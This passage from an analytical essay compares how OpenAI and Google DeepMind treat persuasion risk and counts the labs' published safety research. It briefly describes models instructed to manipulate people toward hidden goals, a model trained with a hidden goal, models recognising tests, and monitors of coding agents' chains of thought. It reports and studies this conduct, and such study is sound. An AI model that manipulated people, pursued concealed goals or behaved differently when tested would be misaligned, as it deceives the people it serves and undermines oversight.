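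A much larger study, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, appeared in July 2025, after OpenAI's decision but before Google DeepMind's. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training for persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models mattered less. The training and instructions worked largely by getting models to include more information, and where they made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make it less accurate.

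This result partly supports each lab's position. If models persuade mostly with facts, much of the measured effect isn't manipulation. But a developer who optimizes a model for persuasion also seems to get more false claims, which is a reason to test models before release.

Two other large studies came too late to inform either decision. In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported experiments on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, which had 2,306 participants, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Opposition voters in the other two countries shifted by about 10 points.

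The last was Google DeepMind's own, published in March 2026. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative techniques, and told another only to pursue the goal without deceiving. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. Everyone then rated their belief again and chose whether to act on it, including with money.

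The model could manipulate people when told to, and it changed both their beliefs and their behaviour. The results varied by subject and by country, so a reassuring finding about British voters might not apply to Indian investors. Models that used manipulative techniques more often were not consistently more successful. A lab therefore can't infer a model's influence just by counting manipulative phrases in its answers. It needs experiments on people, which are slower and more expensive.

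The study can't show that a model meets Google DeepMind's definition of severe harm. The researchers kept the stakes low for ethical reasons, and their measure of success includes people who changed their minds because of a good argument. Still, the lab set its level before it published any results from these tests, starting with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. That earns the lab only partial credit on the last of the five questions, because its definition doesn't include a number.

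### Why the labs differed

The best-documented explanation for the difference is that the labs set different severity criteria. OpenAI required sudden or irreparable harm on an enormous scale, while Google DeepMind did not require the harm to be sudden. But a lab can write criteria to fit a decision it has already made. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, a high rating for persuasion would have barred a release, and its models were approaching that level when it removed the category. The timing is consistent with OpenAI wanting to avoid the restriction, but also with it noticing that its scale was about to block a model for writing persuasive forum replies.

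Measurement may also have mattered. OpenAI said in the same revision that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. Experiments on thousands of people don't fit that schedule. Google DeepMind had staff who had studied manipulation since at least 2024, and some of them worked on the 2026 study. The garbage can model would predict this, because the team already had a solution and the new version of the framework was an occasion to use it. OpenAI's Preparedness team was changing heads that spring, but there is no public evidence that this affected the category.

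The EU published the final Code of Practice in July 2025, after OpenAI's decision and before Google DeepMind's. The Code includes harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must assess, and both labs signed it, so they faced much the same obligation. OpenAI later listed manipulation in its legal document but left it out of its own framework, which suggests that the law can lead a lab to document a risk without changing what the lab considers important.

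Differences between the labs' products explain less. Many people discussed personal matters with ChatGPT, which should have given OpenAI more reason to track persuasion. Google might worry more about elections because it also runs a search engine and YouTube, but the company did not give that as a reason.

Comparing two labs isn't enough to separate these explanations, because the labs differed in nearly all of these respects at once. They had different criteria, staff and timing, and Google DeepMind had newer research to draw on. Any one of these differences would fit both choices perfectly. Comparing more companies helps a little. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's covered persuasion or manipulation. OpenAI had therefore joined the majority, and it acknowledged that Meta's framework, which covers only cyberattacks and chemical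 and biological weapons, had partly informed its criteria. Imitation is a reasonable explanation for OpenAI's choice but a poor one for Google DeepMind's.

A better test would be for OpenAI to run Google DeepMind's experiment, whose materials are public, on its own models. If it found large effects and still left persuasion out of the rewritten framework, a lack of evidence could not explain the omission.

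### Standards that depend on rivals

The April 2025 revision also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

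The argument for this clause is sensible. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 40%. Most attackers will use the rival's model. OpenAI's stricter safeguards then prevent little harm but still get in the way of some legitimate users. Under the clause, OpenAI could loosen its safeguards to stop, say, 50% of attempts.

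If other labs did the same, each could truthfully say that its own change added little risk, because attackers already had a weaker target. But if the careless rival later fixed its model, attackers would find several labs that had dropped from 95% to 50%. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards once the reason for relaxing them is gone.

Cyert and March expected firms to adjust their targets partly based on the results of comparable firms. OpenAI made this habit an explicit option, with a limit on how far its standard can fall. Google DeepMind has a similar provision with fewer conditions. It can treat a release as adding little risk if similar public models have few safeguards, and can accept security that only matches what others apply. Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay a model also depend on its competitors.

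None of this shows that a rival's release has lowered a standard. OpenAI's framework could still impose requirements on the company in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's Critical rating. OpenAI has promised to disclose any use of the clause, and outsiders could then check whether the rival's release came first. Google DeepMind's framework would let it make the same calculation without telling the public.

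## How widely the labs search, judged by what they publish

March's model predicts that an organization will put more and more of its effort into methods it already knows. Testing this requires looking at a lab's effort across many techniques. Labs don't publish their research budgets by topic, but they do publish papers, and several groups have counted these.

### Eighty papers, nine approaches

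Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They listed eleven research approaches, drawing on earlier surveys and expert advice, and used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to the approach that fitted best. Two approaches had no papers. They also asked what commercial reasons a company would have to pursue each approach. The last column gives a main reason for or against.

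| Approach | Papers | Share | Commercial reason for or against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | For: makes assistants more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | For: attracts technical staff and may help meet rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | For: allows use in higher-stakes settings |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | For: regulators increasingly require them |
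| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Against: remedies could make models less capable |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | For: makes answers more reliable |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's deep learning) | 2 | 3% | Against: pays off late, if at all |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | For: helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | 1% | Against: could alarm the public and create liability |
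| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Against: hard to say which company caused a failure |
| Control (limiting harm from a model that may be misaligned) | 0 | 0% | Against: suggests that the company distrusts its own model |

The two largest approaches account for 62.5% of the papers. The Herfindahl index measures concentration across the whole list by squaring each approach's share and adding the squares:

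(31² + 19² + 10² + 9² + 3² + 3² + 2² + 2² + 1²) / 80² = 1,530 / 6,400 ≈ 0.24

The index is the chance that two papers drawn at random, with the first put back before the second is drawn, take the same approach. It would be 1 if every paper took the same approach, and 0.11 if the labs had spread their papers evenly over nine approaches. Dividing 1 by the index gives 4.2, so the papers are about as concentrated as if the labs had divided them equally among four approaches.

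That figure depends heavily on how the analysts defined their categories. "Enhancing human feedback" covers ordinary RLHF, Constitutional AI, debate and weak-to-strong generalization, which have little in common as techniques. If Delaney and colleagues had split that category into groups of 16 and 15 papers, the index would fall to 0.16, equivalent to about six approaches of equal size, without any change in the research. The figure also pools three companies, so the research would look fairly varied even if each company had studied only one approach, different from the others'.

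### Do commercial reasons explain the pattern?

Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and a more useful product. RLHF offers all three, since it makes a chatbot more helpful, less likely to offend people and less likely to give illegal advice. Safety evaluations help a company satisfy regulators, and a company that designs its own tests can make them easy to pass. Model organisms offer much less. A company that builds a deceptive model on purpose may encourage new rules, and its research could be used in court as evidence that it knew of the danger.

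Interpretability fits this account less well. Most customers hardly notice it, and it improves products only indirectly. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do. Honesty also fits poorly, because it would be very valuable to customers but the labs published only three papers on it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that some of the work may still be too theoretical for companies, and that companies may keep useful results to themselves.

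With that much flexibility, an incentive-based explanation could fit almost any set of numbers. Delaney and colleagues also made forecasts, which are a better test. They expected companies to remain reluctant to study model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, although they thought Anthropic might continue with model organisms. They expected somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

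### What companies study less than universities do

The 80 papers concern how to build a safe model, so they leave out most research on what happens once people use it. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) included both kinds of research in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They started with 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability.

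Companies devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety than universities did, about 16% against 12%, but the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with what Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk areas of use. The table converts their counts into papers per 1,000 on generative AI. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, so two authors out of four count as half a paper.

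| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and reward hacking | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Factual and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies publish clearly less than universities on medicine, misinformation and finance, but about twice as much, relative to their output, on factual and coding errors. Customers notice those errors quickly, so the difference supports the argument from incentives. Both groups publish very little on persuasion and sycophancy. The counts come from keywords in titles and abstracts, which miss papers that use other words, so the small differences aren't meaningful.

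Some subjects get almost no attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, looked for research on how relying on AI affects people's thinking and mental health, including addiction and the loss of skills. They found only 10 papers on these dangers among about 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025, and none on the loss of skills. AI companies also gave these dangers little space in their technical documents from 2022 to 2025.

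### Have the labs filled the gaps since 2024?

The newer counts differ on which lab is becoming more interested in safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, all up to the end of 2025. The author had a Gemini model estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. Anthropic's share fell, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly.

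Anthropic's decline is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the author acknowledges, the company may simply have published more about products such as Claude Code. It also has a separate blog for alignment research, which the count seems to omit. OpenAI's trend is based on only 59 posts over ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points.

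The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, counts papers relevant to extreme risks instead. It extends a list that another researcher had compiled up to July 2025.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| 2026, to 31 May | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Anthropic's safety papers therefore nearly tripled while safety's share of its blog posts fell, which is possible if its other posts increased even faster. These totals aren't broken down by approach, so they can't be used to calculate a newer Herfindahl index. Evidence on the gaps of 2024 has to come from what the labs do and whom they support.

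Control has advanced the most. OpenAI now monitors its standard internal coding agents with a system that reads their full histories, including chains of thought, and reports actions that may conflict with what the user wanted. Anthropic has continued with model organisms, as Delaney and colleagues thought it might. For example, it trained a model with a hidden goal for its own researchers to uncover. According to the Future of Life Institute, staff at all three labs now mentor outside researchers on both subjects through MATS, an AI safety training program.

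Multi-agent safety does not appear in the institute's lists of mentoring topics. The labs show at most slight interest in safety by design, through a Google DeepMind research fund that includes "robust safety guarantees" among its priorities. So the forecast on control did well. The one on model organisms was right about Anthropic, but the mentoring suggests that OpenAI and Google DeepMind are less reluctant to study them than Delaney and colleagues expected. The lists are weak evidence on multi-agent safety and safety by design, because a lab may study a subject without mentoring anyone in it. Google DeepMind already had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems in 2024, and published relevant work that the original search had missed.

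### Why papers are a poor measure of exploration

Researchers seldom write papers about approaches that fail, though Google DeepMind did report its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. A count of papers can therefore miss much of a lab's exploration. A hypothetical lab might assign two researchers to each of ten approaches and publish only on the two that work. Another lab that put all twenty of its researchers on those two approaches from the start would also publish on two, although the first lab explored five times as many.

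Secrecy also varies by lab and by subject. Research on robustness can help attackers, so labs have a good reason to withhold it. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that several institutions published less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that competition and the lab's new responsibility for Gemini contributed to this. The fall in Google DeepMind's safety papers from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025 may therefore reflect less publishing rather than less research.

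Counting papers also ignores how much work went into each one. The first paper on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers drew on thousands of hours of attacks by outside testers, but it counts the same as a short theoretical note. Weighting papers by citations requires complete records, and the dataset that Strauss and colleagues used apparently lacks the full record of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. That paper had about 13,000 citations, more than the 8,127 they credit to all of Anthropic's work on generative AI.

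Even a perfect count of papers wouldn't show which techniques a lab uses. A lab could seem to be exploring because its researchers now publish only on newer ideas, while it still uses the same old technique on every model.

### Habit, or a division of labour?

A narrow research program is less worrying if universities and nonprofits explore what the labs neglect. Control may be an example. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper under that name, written outside the labs by Ryan Greenblatt and others at Redwood Research, and predicted that companies would follow if outsiders showed that the approach was promising. OpenAI's monitoring resembles what the Redwood researchers proposed, although it could also have grown out of the company's own work on chains of thought. Labs also pay for some outside exploration. In February 2026, OpenAI pledged $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment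 research created by the UK AI Security Institute.

This arrangement works only if outsiders have what they need. They can study control or multi-agent safety with public models, but only the companies have full records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues argue that these companies have legal and commercial reasons not to publish what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic offer outside researchers credits for using their models, usually up to about $1,000, but reserve deeper access for selected testers. Universities publish relatively more than companies on AI in medicine, but mostly without seeing what patients and doctors ask the models.

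The labs' emphasis on interpretability is also hard to explain as a division of labour between labs and universities. Delaney and colleagues thought universities might be especially well suited to this work, because much of it doesn't require the largest models. Labs have an advantage when the work concerns their own newest models, as when Anthropic examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized when it was being tested. But if each group did the work it was best placed to do, universities would probably do more of the basic research, and companies would publish more on the harms that only they can see.

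Chalkidis and Søgaard go further and argue that academic researchers increasingly follow the companies, which have more money and computing power and hire away much of the talent. If so, universities will tend to overlook the same problems as the companies. There is almost no work on addiction or the loss of skills, which fits this argument. But the same paper offers a simpler explanation, that these harms develop over many conversations and are hard for anyone to test. Chalkidis and Søgaard say their reasons rest heavily on their own perception.

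Commercial incentives explain more of the published pattern than habit does, since labs publish most on work that improves their products or helps them satisfy regulators. Habit could still matter within an approach, where these counts can't show it. For example, Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams recently changed their aims, but this would hardly show under the 2024 categories because most of their papers would still count as interpretability. To detect such shifts, outsiders would need to know how many researchers worked on each method, including methods the lab dropped.
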